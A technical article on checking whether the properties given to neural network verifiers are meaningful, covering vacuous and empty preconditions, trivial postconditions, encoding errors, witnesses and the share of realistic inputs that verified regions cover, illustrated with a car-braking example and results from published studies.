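# Checking that the properties given to neural network verifiers are the right ones

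## What a verifier proves and what it takes on trust

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a trained network and a statement about how the network should behave, and tries to prove the statement for every input it covers. Testing cannot do this, because tests check finitely many inputs and a network over real numbers has infinitely many. Earlier certification work on ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that once neural networks choose the advisories, even that many simulations cannot rule out faulty behaviour between the sampled points.

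Neural network verifiers have become good at settling the problems they are given. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the field's annual competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. But the statement to prove comes from people, or from a script that people wrote, and a verifier cannot judge whether that statement is useful, so it will prove a useless one just as readily.

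### The verification question

Most verifiers accept statements of one form. Let N be the network, P a condition on the input and Q a condition on the output. The verifier has to decide whether

for all x, P(x) implies Q(N(x)).

A statement of this form is a property. The precondition P specifies which inputs the property covers, and the postcondition Q specifies what the output must be like on those inputs. Both are usually linear, for instance upper and lower bounds on each coordinate (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025, *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*).

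Suppose a neural network helps a car decide when to brake, based on the distance d to the vehicle ahead, from 0 to 100 m, and the closing speed v, from 0 to 30 m/s. Other code first divides d by 100 and v by 30, so the network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. It computes a score for "brake" and a score for "coast", and the car does whichever scores higher. The property to verify is that brake scores higher than coast whenever d ≤ 20 and v ≥ 15. This seems reasonable, because at 20 m and 15 m/s the two vehicles are 1.3 seconds from contact.

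A complete verifier, which always reaches a definite answer if it has enough time, looks for a counterexample, an x for which P(x) is true and Q(N(x)) is false. In the braking case, a counterexample would have x₁ between 0 and 0.2, x₂ between 0.5 and 1, and a score for coast at least as high as the score for brake.

The search is hard because most of these networks apply the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, at each neuron. ReLU returns max(0, z), which has two straight pieces. When the neuron is on, z passes through unchanged, and when it is off, the output is 0. Once the verifier has assumed a state for every neuron, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the verifier can use linear programming to check whether that case contains a counterexample. Suppose the brake score is ReLU(x₂ − x₁) and the coast score is always 0.2. The network has one neuron, so there are two cases. A counterexample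 needs x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.2 if the neuron is on and x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0 if it is off. Both are impossible because the precondition forces x₂ − x₁ to be at least 0.3, so the property holds. If the coast score were 0.35 instead, the search would find a counterexample at d = 20, v = 15, where the brake score is only 0.3.

With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, and Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete. Their algorithm, Reluplex, delays splitting into cases as long as it can while tightening the bounds on each neuron. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU neurons each, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled the state of all the others. They also proved the method sound, so its answers are correct unless rounding introduces errors. Today's leading tools run a similar case-splitting search on graphics processors.

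The competition writes each specification as the definition of a counterexample, so "sat" (satisfiable) means that a counterexample exists and the property fails. "Unsat" means that none exists, which counts as a proof. A correct "sat" or "unsat" earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time or returning "unknown" scores nothing.

A "sat" answer comes with an input that anyone can run through the network, but an "unsat" answer currently comes with no comparable evidence. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for "unsat" answers as a longer-term goal of the competition. "Unsat" also means only that no such x exists, whatever the reason. In the worked example, none exists because the network's brake score stays high enough throughout the region. Now suppose someone writes the property's 15 m/s threshold in kilometres per hour, as v ≥ 54. The inputs stop at 30, so P is false everywhere,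 every case is empty regardless of the network's weights, and the tool still reports "verified".

The competition also does not reward properties for being worth proving. One of its benchmarks, TLL Verify Bench, picks both the output threshold and the direction of the inequality at random. That is sensible for comparing the speed of tools, but it means a high score is evidence about the verifier and not about anyone's specification.

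### Local robustness and properties over physical quantities

The property that researchers verify most often is local robustness. Given an example x and a distance ε, it requires that

for all x′, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε implies class(N(x′)) = class(N(x)).

The inputs within ε of x form the ε-ball around x. Distance usually means the largest change in any single coordinate, which makes the ball a box. Around the braking input d = 20, v = 15, an ε of 0.05 in scaled units gives a box from 15 to 25 m and from 13.5 to 16.5 m/s. One image benchmark in the 2026 competition uses ε = 1/255 on pictures with 3,072 colour values, so each value can change by at most one brightness step. The largest ε a network tolerates varies from input to input. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network. The first had a counterexample at 0.05 but none at 0.025, and the second had none even at 0.1.

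Robustness dominates because it can be specified without defining what the network should compute. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, which pictures show a pedestrian. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) observe in *The CAISAR Platform* that for images and text, specifying what the network should compute is often impractical or impossible, whereas robustness is always well defined. Given only a set of examples and a value for ε, a script can generate thousands of robustness properties.

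The drawback is that the example stands in for a definition of correct behaviour. Under the formula above, a network that gives x and everything near it the same wrong label is robust at x. It is common to require the dataset's label instead, but that means trusting whoever did the labelling. Either way, the guarantee covers only inputs inside the box. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) says that such properties cover the input space only sparsely. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) calls the approach "data as specification" and describes it as a form of overfitting.

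Properties over physical quantities are much easier to judge than a figure like 1/255. The ACAS Xu networks receive the distance to an intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds. They score five advisories, and the lowest score wins. One property requires that "clear of conflict" not win when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead and flying towards the aircraft, with both moving at 960 feet per second or more. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove this for all 42 networks they tested. An air traffic expert can read such a property and object that 1,800 feet is too short.

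The braking property belongs with these, as do several of the 2026 benchmarks, including one that checks whether predicted power flows stay within the limits of an electricity grid. Some useful requirements do not fit the form because they compare two runs of the network, such as the requirement that a shorter distance should never lower the brake score. Verifiers can handle these by running two copies of the network side by side, which takes more computation.

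### How a property can fail its purpose

Even if the verifier makes no mistakes, its answer can be of little use because the property, or the set of properties it belongs to, is flawed.

- The property covers no inputs. The slip with v ≥ 54 is an example, and every network passes, whatever its weights. This is the plainest kind of vacuous property, one that is proved although part of it plays no role in the proof.
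- It asks for nothing. If the brake score comes out of a ReLU, then "the brake score is at least 0" holds for a trained network and for one with random weights.
- It covers only inputs that never occur. A radar that cannot measure distances below 2 m will never deliver d ≤ 1, so a proof about that strip protects no one.
- It demands the wrong output. Requiring the car to brake whenever d ≤ 100 and v ≥ 5 would have it braking with 20 seconds to spare.
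- It is mis-encoded: people agreed on the right property and the verifier received another. Divide 20 by 30 and 15 by 100, each by the other's range, and the region now runs out to 67 m and down to 4.5 m/s.
- A needed property is missing. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 56 m to shed 30 m/s, and the braking property covers nothing beyond 20 m.

Wrong properties also appear in serious work. Another ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour later proved to be acceptable, since the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory. The verifier had correctly found violations of a property that was itself wrong.

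Encoding errors are easy to make because the verifier's input is so different from what an engineer would write. The published ACAS Xu properties are in feet and radians, but the files given to the verifier hold scaled values, in which a score of 1,500 becomes about 3.99. This difference between meaningful units and bare vectors is called the embedding gap. Alberti and colleagues tried to close it by building the scaling into the network, so that the property could stay in its original units, and then ran several verifiers on both versions. Two of them, PyRAT and nnenum, never gave contradictory results, though PyRAT often ran out of time on the new version and nnenum sometimes crashed. A third, the Python interface to the verifier Marabou, reported counterexamples to three properties where none should exist. Further investigation found an inconsistency between that interface and Marabou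 itself. The fault therefore seems to have been in a tool and not in the properties, but finding it took two encodings of the same property.

The writer can also make a mistake when negating the property, which has to be done by hand because the standard file format describes counterexamples, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. Negation is simple when the property compares two scores. For a classifier with ten classes, a counterexample is an input on which any one of the nine other classes beats the right class. If the writer puts "and" where "or" belongs, the verifier looks for an input on which all nine beat it. The verifier would then miss ordinary misclassifications, and the network would look far more robust than it is. Proofreading may not catch the mistake, because the file for a single robustness property of an image classifier can run to a couple of thousand lines.

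Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the first version of VNN-LIB, the standard language for these files, had no formal syntax, so tools implemented incompatible variants of it. It also had no formal semantics to define which mathematical problem a file represented. The new version supplies both, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a file written in it. This removes disagreements about what a file means, but a file can still specify a property that its author did not intend.

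Rounding adds a smaller uncertainty. Many verifiers analyze networks as if they computed with real numbers, but deployed networks use floating point, and researchers have constructed floating-point counterexamples to properties that such verifiers had proved. To allow for rounding, earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints by no more than a small tolerance. But loosening the constraints changes the problem, so one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the loosened one, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules apply no tolerance to the input region.

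### Proving a property and validating it

Proving a property shows that a network satisfies it. Validating the property means checking whether it expresses what people need from the network, which depends on things outside both the property and the network, such as the road, the aircraft or the designers' intentions. A network can therefore provably satisfy a property that nobody should want, or fail one that is valid.

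Part of the validation can sometimes be a proof. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a chain in which the property proved of the network implies that the network and its scaling code together behave correctly in physical units, which in turn implies a property of the whole program. *Vehicle* (2024) completes such a chain for a car controller. Attempting this kind of proof would expose an empty property, because nothing of interest follows from it. It would also expose the gap left by the braking property. Anyone trying to derive "the car never hits the vehicle ahead" would get stuck at 40 m and 30 m/s, where no property requires the car to brake, and would discover that one is missing.

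People still have to accept the statement at the end of the chain, though "never hits the vehicle ahead" is easier to judge than bounds on scaled numbers. The chain also needs a mathematical model of the surroundings. *Vehicle* describes its own controller as a toy scenario and acknowledges that real environments are far more complicated. For an image classifier, there is often no model to start from. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should cover the inputs a network will receive in operation, but in most cases nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set.

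## Properties that hold for empty reasons

Some faults in a property are logical, so they can be found without knowing anything about the road or the aircraft. Engineers who verify computer chips encountered these faults long before anyone verified neural networks, and most of the checks below originated with those engineers.

### Vacuity in hardware verification

A model checker is a program that checks whether a property holds in every state a circuit can reach. A standard example is the property that a grant eventually follows every request. This property holds in a circuit that never sends a request, and it would still hold if any other event replaced the grant. Hardware engineers call this antecedent failure, because the "if" part of the property is never true and so the "then" part doesn't affect the result.

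Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa reported that typically about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design. They said a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment (the model of the circuit's external inputs). Ball and Kupferman quote this passage in *Vacuity in Testing*. It describes the group's experience and gives no counts.

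Beer's group also gave the first formal treatment of vacuity. A system M satisfies a formula φ vacuously if φ holds in M and has some part ψ that could be replaced with anything without making φ fail. Checking this requires only two replacements. *LASA* (2025), which applies the test to chip security properties generated with the help of a language model, states the theorem that ψ has no effect exactly when φ gets the same verdict with "true" in place of ψ as with "false". For a single occurrence of ψ, it is enough to test the replacement that makes φ harder to satisfy, which is "false" if ψ is under an even number of negations and "true" if the number is odd.

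The request property can be written as "always, either no request or a later grant". The request is under one negation, so the check replaces it with "true", which leaves "grants keep coming, with or without requests". It replaces the grant with "false", which leaves "no request ever occurs". If either new formula holds, the original passed vacuously. If "no request ever occurs" fails, the model checker returns a run that contains a request, and a grant follows it because the original property holds. Such a run is called an interesting witness, meaning that the property holds in it and the replaced part matters.

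The check can find more problems when it replaces more parts of a formula. Beer's group replaced one part per formula, while Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae* (2002), replaced each of the smallest parts in turn. On a floating-point multiplier, the single replacement revealed no problem. For the property that valid inputs at the start give a valid output, 20 of the thorough check's 24 replacements passed. This revealed two faults. The model of the environment never set the signal that starts a multiplication, and an overflow could corrupt the top bit of the exponent. The check also showed that the output was always valid, whatever the inputs, so the property held without its precondition.

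In another of Purandare and Somenzi's examples, a model of philosophers who share chopsticks, the thorough check flagged parts of the formula that had no effect on the result only because the formula described a condition in a roundabout way. They accept that such a report is noise. So the claim that vacuous passes always point to a real problem fits the coarse check better than the thorough one.

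The 20% figure is a reason to run the check on neural network properties, but it is not an estimate of what the check will find. In hardware, whether a request ever occurs depends on the circuit and its environment. A neural network can be given any input, so an ordinary precondition, which restricts only inputs, can be empty only if its clauses contradict each other. The precondition of a local robustness property is never empty, because the ε-ball always contains the example at its centre. Contradictions are more likely in properties that people write by hand over physical quantities. The kind of antecedent failure seen in hardware can also occur when a precondition mentions neurons, because whether any input satisfies it then depends on the network's weights.

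### Preconditions that no input meets

Replacing the postcondition of a property with "false" leaves "no x satisfies P", and a proof of that shows that the precondition is empty.

One slip in scaling can cause this. Suppose someone converts the braking property's distance limit to the network's 0–1 scale, forgets to convert the speed limit, and writes

0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.2 and 15 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.

No number is both at least 15 and at most 1, so the verifier returns "unsat" almost immediately, whatever the network's weights are, as with the mistaken bound v ≥ 54. A fast result is only weak evidence that something is wrong, because many useful properties are also easy to prove.

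A box is empty if the lower bound of any coordinate exceeds its upper bound. For a polytope, a region defined by several linear inequalities, a linear program decides whether any point satisfies them all. If none does, the program can also return non-negative multipliers with which the inequalities add up to a contradiction. The inequalities with non-zero multipliers are the ones that conflict. Here they are x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ −15, which add up to 0 ≤ −14.

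The linear program is needed because clauses that each look sensible can be impossible to satisfy together. For example, a precondition for moderate speeds with contact less than two seconds away might be d ≥ 50, v ≤ 20 and d ≤ 2v. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together require a distance of at least 50 m and at most 40 m. If the precondition is a union of several regions, which the competition's format allows, each region needs its own test, because the union can be nonempty even when one of its regions is empty.

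The test also has to include the full legal range of every input. Suppose the file with the scaling slip had left out x₂ ≤ 1. The region would then contain points, but x₂ = 15 stands for a closing speed of 450 m/s. The example network's brake score is ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is at least 14.8 throughout that region, and its coast score is 0.2, so it always brakes there. The verifier would have proved a true statement, but a useless one, because it would cover only cars closing faster than the speed of sound.

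A linear program is not enough to check whether any input satisfies a precondition that mentions neurons. For example, adding the clause "the neuron is off" to the correctly scaled braking property makes its precondition impossible to satisfy, because the neuron is off only when x₂ ≤ x₁ and the other clauses force x₂ − x₁ to be at least 0.3. This depends on the network's weights, so it can't be seen from the property's wording, and with different weights the same precondition could cover many inputs. Checking it requires running a verifier on the query "does any x satisfy P?", which is as hard in general as verification itself. A precondition that admits only the outputs of a generative network also needs a verifier, and the search then has to run through the generator. In both cases the desired result is "sat", which means that some input satisfies the precondition.

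### Postconditions that any output meets

A property can also pass because its postcondition, Q, excludes nothing. Let R be the set of outputs that the last layer could produce with any weights. If every output in R satisfies Q, then every network with that last layer has the property, trained or not. When Q is linear, a few linear programs can check this by searching R for an output that violates Q.

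If the brake and coast scores both come out of a ReLU, R contains all pairs of non-negative numbers. "The brake score is at least 0" holds on all of R, but "brake beats coast" fails when the brake score is 0 and the coast score is 1. Some trivial postconditions are harder to spot. Many classifiers end in a softmax layer, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. With ten classes, "the winning class gets a probability of at least 0.1" always holds, even though it looks like a requirement of confidence. The ten probabilities average 0.1, and the largest can't be below the average.

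*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) describes the same problem in hardware, where the environment alone can guarantee a property, so the property holds for any circuit placed in that environment. A neural network's output layer can have the same effect, guaranteeing a property whatever the earlier layers compute.

Indexing mistakes produce the same result. If the writer compares score 0 with itself instead of with score 1, the verifier searches for an input on which a number is smaller than itself. VNN-LIB 2.0, the current language for verifier files, would not catch this mistake. It rejects comparisons without variables, such as 0.0 ≤ 1.0, but only because the variables determine the numeric type, as Roy and colleagues explain. A comparison of a variable with itself has a type, so it passes.

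### Removing clauses and tightening demands

A property can have a satisfiable precondition and a nontrivial postcondition and still contain parts that don't affect whether it holds. One can find these parts by verifying a harder version of the property, either removing a clause from the precondition so that it covers more inputs or requiring a larger margin in the postcondition. If the harder version still holds, the removed clause was unnecessary or the network satisfies a larger margin than the original property required.

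The table applies several such changes to the braking property, using the example network.

| Change to the property | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace the postcondition with "false" | Fails, for instance at d = 10, v = 22.5, so the precondition is not empty |
| Remove d ≤ 20 | Fails at d = 100, v = 15, where the brake score is 0 |
| Remove v ≥ 15 | Fails at d = 20, v = 0, where the brake score is 0 |
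| Require brake to beat coast by more than 0.05 | Holds |
| Require brake to beat coast by more than 0.15 | Fails at d = 20, v = 15, where the lead is 0.1 |

Removing either clause would make the property fail, and the smallest lead in the region is 0.1. A lead in score has no natural unit, so the slack is easier to interpret in the units of the inputs. With v ≥ 15 unchanged, the property still holds if one raises the maximum distance from 20 m to any value below 30 m. With d ≤ 20 unchanged, it still holds if one lowers the minimum speed from 15 m/s to any value above 12 m/s.

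Finding an idle clause is useful when people would want the stronger property that holds without it. Suppose the precondition had also contained v ≤ 25 because its author was unsure about the highest speeds. The property still holds without that clause, so the proof extends to 30 m/s. The multiplier that always gave a valid output is a similar case.

But if the property still holds after d ≤ 20 is removed, the car brakes at a closing speed of 15 m/s even when the other vehicle is 100 m away, nearly seven seconds before a collision. The braking property is still true, but the check has shown that the network brakes far too often. A solver cannot distinguish these two outcomes, because the difference depends on what the car ought to do.

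The check needs one more verification run per clause. This is manageable for a property over five physical quantities but impractical for a robustness property with two bounds on each of 3,072 colour values. For robustness, it is more useful to raise ε until the property fails. A run that times out is inconclusive. In hardware verification, Purandare and Somenzi kept the extra computation small by checking a formula and all its variants in a single pass, so that the variants shared most of the work.

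It may be possible to find idle clauses from the original proof, without running the verifier again. *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution* (2012) proves that, for a common temporal logic, finding idle parts and finding unsatisfiable cores reduce to each other. An unsatisfiable core is a part of a contradictory formula that is contradictory on its own. The braking example shows how this could work for networks. With the neuron on, a counterexample needs x₂ − x₁ ≤ 0.2. Adding x₁ ≤ 0.2 and −x₂ ≤ −0.5 gives 0 ≤ −0.1, which is impossible. With the neuron off, the same two clauses give 0 ≤ −0.3. The clause v ≤ 25 appears in neither sum, so it was idle. A clause that this proof uses could still be idle, because another proof might not need it. Verifiers would also have to record which bounds they used.

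Removing clauses one at a time does not show whether the property would still hold if several were removed together. If d ≤ 20 appears twice, the property still holds when either copy is removed but fails when both are.

### Clauses that are idle for every network

Some redundancy in a specification does not depend on the network. In *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues define it for specifications that engineers write before any system exists. A specification is inherently vacuous if it is equivalent to a version of itself in which some part may take any value. One of their examples requires that a grant eventually comes if the system is busy, and that a grant eventually comes if the system is not busy. Together, these requirements mean "a grant always eventually comes", so the busy signal has no effect.

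Under another natural definition, a specification is inherently vacuous if every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. Fisman and colleagues proved that the two definitions are equivalent for the systems they consider. They also showed that, for the temporal logic in question, testing for inherent vacuity takes at most polynomial memory, the same bound as for testing whether the specification is satisfiable.

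A set of network properties can be redundant in the same way. For example, the set might include both the braking property and another that requires the car to brake whenever d ≤ 10 and v ≥ 20. Every input that meets the second precondition also meets the first, so the added property excludes no network that the first doesn't already exclude, and a report that lists both as proved contains only one result. For linear preconditions with the same postcondition, a linear program can confirm the overlap. The maximum of d over the smaller region is 10, which is below the first property's limit of 20, and the speed clause can be checked in the same way.

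A purely logical check can miss a redundant clause when the redundancy depends on arithmetic. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the requirement that, within 10 seconds, either the speed exceeds 100 or it exceeds 80 within a further 10 seconds. The clause about 100 is redundant, since a speed above 100 is also above 80, but a checker that treats the two comparisons as unrelated symbols does not detect this. The paper solves this by splitting the speeds into non-overlapping ranges before running the check. Linear programs work with the inequalities directly, so they don't need this step.

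### Constant and untrained networks

One can also keep the property and replace the network with a constant one, which returns the same scores for every input. A constant network has learned nothing, so any property it satisfies is worth rechecking.

A constant classifier satisfies local robustness at every x and for every ε because its predicted class never changes. If the property instead requires the prediction to match the dataset's label, the classifier passes on every example of the class it predicts and fails on the rest.

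Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. A classifier that always answers "cat" gets the 100 cats right and is provably robust on all of them. A trained network gets 900 images right and is provably robust on 720 of those. As a share of correctly classified images, robustness is 100% for the constant classifier and 80% for the trained network. As a share of all images, those both correctly classified and provably robust make up 10% for the constant classifier and 72% for the trained network. Reports of robustness therefore have to include accuracy or use this combined share. The combined share can also mislead when the classes are unequal. If 95% of the test images show cats, the constant classifier scores 95%, so reports should also include the share of the largest class.

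If every property in a set has a non-empty precondition, some constant network passes the whole set if and only if a single output y satisfies every postcondition. Such a network can be built by setting the last layer's weights to zero and choosing its biases to produce y. For example, a network that always brakes passes the braking property alone. A second property could require coast to rank above brake whenever d ≥ 80 and v ≤ 5, when contact is at least 16 seconds away. No output can rank brake above coast and coast above brake, so no constant network passes both properties. This test does not apply to the first form of local robustness, because its postcondition refers to the network's own answer at x.

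The share of untrained networks that satisfy a property is a baseline for judging a trained network's pass. If random weights treat the two scores alike, half of the networks score brake above coast at any given input. At most half can therefore satisfy the braking property over its whole region, and the share may come close to half if the region is small. For the ACAS Xu property that "clear of conflict" must not be chosen when an intruder is close ahead, the maximum is 80%, since there are five advisories. A collision avoidance system must still satisfy these properties, but a single pass is weak evidence that the network has learned what the property describes. A property that 99 of 100 random networks pass is trivially satisfied, or close to it.

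Replacing the whole network is a drastic form of a technique hardware engineers use to look for missing properties. *Sanity checks in formal verification* (Reid, 2021) summarises a paper by Orna Kupferman that treats vacuity and coverage as two forms of one idea. Engineers test for vacuity by changing the property and checking whether it still holds, and for coverage by changing the system and checking whether any property fails. In the braking network, raising the coast score from 0.2 to 0.25 makes no property fail, because the brake score never falls below 0.3 in the region. If that change would matter to passengers, for instance by making the car brake later at 25 m, the set of properties is incomplete.

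### Witnesses

The easiest safeguard is to return an example with every proof. Once the verifier has proved a property, any input that meets the precondition can serve as the example, because the proof guarantees that its output meets the postcondition. If the precondition is a box, the example can be its centre. For the braking property, the centre is d = 10, v = 22.5, where the brake score is 0.65 and the coast score is 0.2.

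A witness is more informative when shown with a near miss for each clause, meaning an input that breaks only that clause and on which the network behaves differently. The brake score is 0.1 and the car coasts at both d = 40, v = 15 and d = 20, v = 9. Together with the witness, these near misses show a reader what the property covers and what each of its limits contributes. The verifier has already found such a point whenever removing a clause made the property fail, so no extra search is needed.

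Converting a witness back to physical units can also expose errors that leave the region non-empty. For example, an erroneous input of x₂ = 15 in a file of scaled numbers is easier to notice when it is written as a closing speed of 450 m/s. Some specification languages express properties in physical units from the start, which makes this conversion unnecessary.

Recorded examples may not include a witness, an input that meets the precondition. If none does, the tests pass vacuously, even though the property may be sound. Ball and Kupferman call vacuity weak when it depends on the tests, which may mean only that there are too few of them. Strong vacuity does not depend on the tests and is a reason to re-examine the property or the system. A linear program can show that the region defined by the precondition is not empty by constructing a point in it, but this does not show whether such inputs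 occur in practice.

### What current tools check

A commercial tool for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, already does much of this. Certora's *Checking Specifications* describes a vacuity check that appends "assert false" to each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reaches its assertions. In Certora's example, the rule begins by requiring that address 0 have a balance of zero, but the contract rejects any query about address 0, so no run gets past the first line. Certora notes that in practice vacuous rules usually result from a combination of requirements rather than one bad line.

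A separate check removes the preconditions and the operations and tests whether the final assertion is true by itself. It catches a rule that was meant to compare a balance before and after a transfer but compares the later balance with itself. According to Certora's *Prover Release Notes* (2025), the April 2025 version added the basic vacuity check for programs on the Solana blockchain. Certora also warns that passing the vacuity check does not measure coverage. To measure that, it recommends changing the program and checking whether the rules detect the change.

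Network verification has nothing as complete. The nearest equivalent is in Vehicle, the specification language used for the car controller proof. Vehicle's changelog records a warning for trivial properties, which Vehicle can settle without calling a verifier. The warning should catch some contradictions between constants, but not those that remain undetected until the verifier runs. A copy of the release history, on the *Vehicle-lang* page of the software security company Safety, lists another warning, for input variables without proper bounds. That warning addresses the region that extends to 450 m/s.

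Vehicle's users can also write the precondition test themselves. The manual page *Verifying a specification* explains that the language accepts "there exists" as well as "for all", and that Vehicle returns a witness when it proves an existence statement. A single property can combine both kinds of statement, so that it passes only if brake always wins in the region and the region contains at least one point.

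The underlying verifiers may not handle that query correctly, because it unusually has input constraints but no output constraints. In a bug report from August 2023, listed on its *Issues* page, the verifier Marabou returned "unsat" for constant inputs with no output constraints. The right answer is "sat", because the constant input is a solution. Anyone testing a one-point precondition this way would have wrongly concluded that it was empty. Vehicle added a warning for queries that run into this bug.

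VNN-LIB 2.0 does not require a non-empty precondition. A file is a list of assertions, and the verifier checks whether some input makes all of them true. The language does not mark which assertions belong to the precondition. A script could often find them by collecting the assertions that mention only inputs, and then test whether any input satisfies them. This fails when one assertion mixes inputs and outputs. The new version also lets users refer to hidden neurons, which makes it easier to write preconditions that only a verifier can show to be empty. Cordeiro and colleagues had already observed that users find it difficult to check whether a specification in the earlier version of VNN-LIB is correct.

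Under the rules in the report by Ladner and colleagues, the competition also rewards a proof without testing whether the input region contains a point. Comparing the tools' answers would not reveal an empty region, because every correct tool would answer "unsat". One entrant, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It searches for a counterexample and then tries a quick proof by bounding the outputs. It is meant partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to separate the tools. The problems it solves would be a sensible place to start looking for trivial properties, although an easy proof is not evidence that a property is trivial.

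No published network verification benchmark seems to have a documented case of an empty precondition, and no survey seems to have looked for one. The closest recorded failure involved a verifier in the 2023 competition, which reported every problem in a vision transformer benchmark as proved and turned out to be unsound there. No tool found a counterexample to any problem in that benchmark. If the expected answer is always "unsat", a benchmark cannot expose a tool that wrongly returns "unsat" on other problems. Replacing a property's postcondition with "false" creates a problem whose correct answer is known to be "sat" once someone has found a point in the input region, so the same query can test both the property and the tool.

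## Whether verified regions contain inputs that occur in practice

A linear program can find a point that meets a precondition, but the network may never receive that point as an input in practice. Checking this requires collecting a sample of realistic inputs and counting how many the properties cover.

### Support

Let Ψ be a set of properties and D a sample of inputs. The support of Ψ on D is

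support(Ψ, D) = (number of inputs in D that meet the precondition of at least one property in Ψ) ÷ (number of inputs in D).

If Ψ contains only properties that the verifier has proved, this is the share of the sample that lies in the verified region.

Suppose a test car records 10,000 time steps. In 120 of them, d ≤ 20 and v ≥ 15, so the braking property has a support of 1.2%. A second property requires the car to coast whenever d ≥ 80 and v ≤ 5, and 2,600 steps meet that precondition. The example network satisfies both properties, and their joint support is 27.2%. Adding the redundant property for d ≤ 10 and v ≥ 20 doesn't change the joint support, because the formula counts each step once and these steps are already among the 120. Listing the count for each property is also useful, because one broad property can make the joint support high even when no recorded input meets the preconditions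 of several others.

Measuring support takes little compute. If the preconditions restrict only inputs, a script can compare each recorded input with the bounds without running the verifier or the network. If a precondition involves neurons, the script also has to run the network once per input.

The sample must not contain the examples from which the properties were made, because ε-balls always have 100% support on the examples they are centered on. With recordings, holding out whole drives is better than holding out single time steps, because steps a tenth of a second apart are almost the same input.

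The recorded values should also pass through the deployed network's scaling code, because the number of steps that fall inside the region can then reveal encoding errors. If someone swaps the two ranges when scaling the braking limits, perhaps 1,900 of the 10,000 steps fall inside the region. An engineer who expected emergencies to be rare would then have a reason to check the file.

### The trade-off between proof and support

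Properties are easier to prove on smaller regions, because a property that holds on a region also holds on every part of it. But shrinking a region leaves it with the same number of sampled inputs or fewer. In the extreme case, a ball with ε = 0 contains only its own example, and running the network once is enough to check the property.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured this trade-off on small classifiers meant to screen messages before they reach a chatbot. One recognises questions such as "Are you a robot?", so the chatbot can disclose what it is, and another recognises medical queries. A language model first converts each sentence into an embedding, here a list of 30 numbers, and the classifier receives only those numbers. Both classifiers were right on about 94% of test sentences.

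The researchers drew regions around the positive training sentences, 3,400 about robots and 989 about medicine. They then used ERAN, an incomplete verifier that sometimes fails to prove true properties, to try to prove that every point in a region is classified as positive. For the sample, they automatically altered the same training sentences, producing 144,500 robot questions and 11,209 medical queries. Most alterations were typing errors or changes to single words, such as a swapped letter, a repeated word or a different tense. For the medical queries, they also used a language model called Polyjuice to rewrite whole sentences.

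| Regions | Robot questions: regions proved | Robot questions: support | Medical queries: regions proved | Medical queries: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls with ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Balls with ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes built from rephrasings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around all positive sentences, trimmed to exclude negative ones | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

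The 989 balls of radius ε = 0.005 around medical queries contained only 10 of the 11,209 altered sentences, so a query with one typing error would almost always fall outside the verified region. Yet this ε has the best result by share of regions proved. Casadio and colleagues conclude that anyone reporting the share proved should also report support.

The support figures in the table count every region, whether or not ERAN proved it. This matters most for the balls with ε = 0.05 around robot questions, which held 38.47% of the sample even though ERAN proved none of them. The support of the proved regions alone is the most useful single number.

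The trade-off is strict only when one region lies inside another. A region of a different shape can contain more inputs and also be easier to verify. A rephrasing box is the smallest box that contains a sentence and several rephrasings of it, with the axes rotated so that the boxes fit more tightly. It is wide in the directions in which rephrasings vary and narrow in the others. On robot questions, these boxes had about the same average volume as the balls with ε = 0.05, but ERAN verified more of them and they contained more of the sample.

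Marabou, a complete verifier, proved 37.96% of the medical balls with ε = 0.05, compared with 5.00% for ERAN, so part of the apparent effect of larger regions came from ERAN's weakness. Training also increased the share of regions proved. After Casadio and colleagues trained a medical classifier to resist the worst points they could find in each rephrasing box, Marabou proved 82.24% of the boxes and α,β-CROWN proved 88.41%. The support of the full set of boxes stayed at 28.74%, because it depends only on the boxes and the sample.

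### Why no test image falls inside a verified ball

The result can be starker for images. Geng and colleagues used distances to estimate coverage in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and reported that neighbourhoods of the training images covered 0% of the test images.

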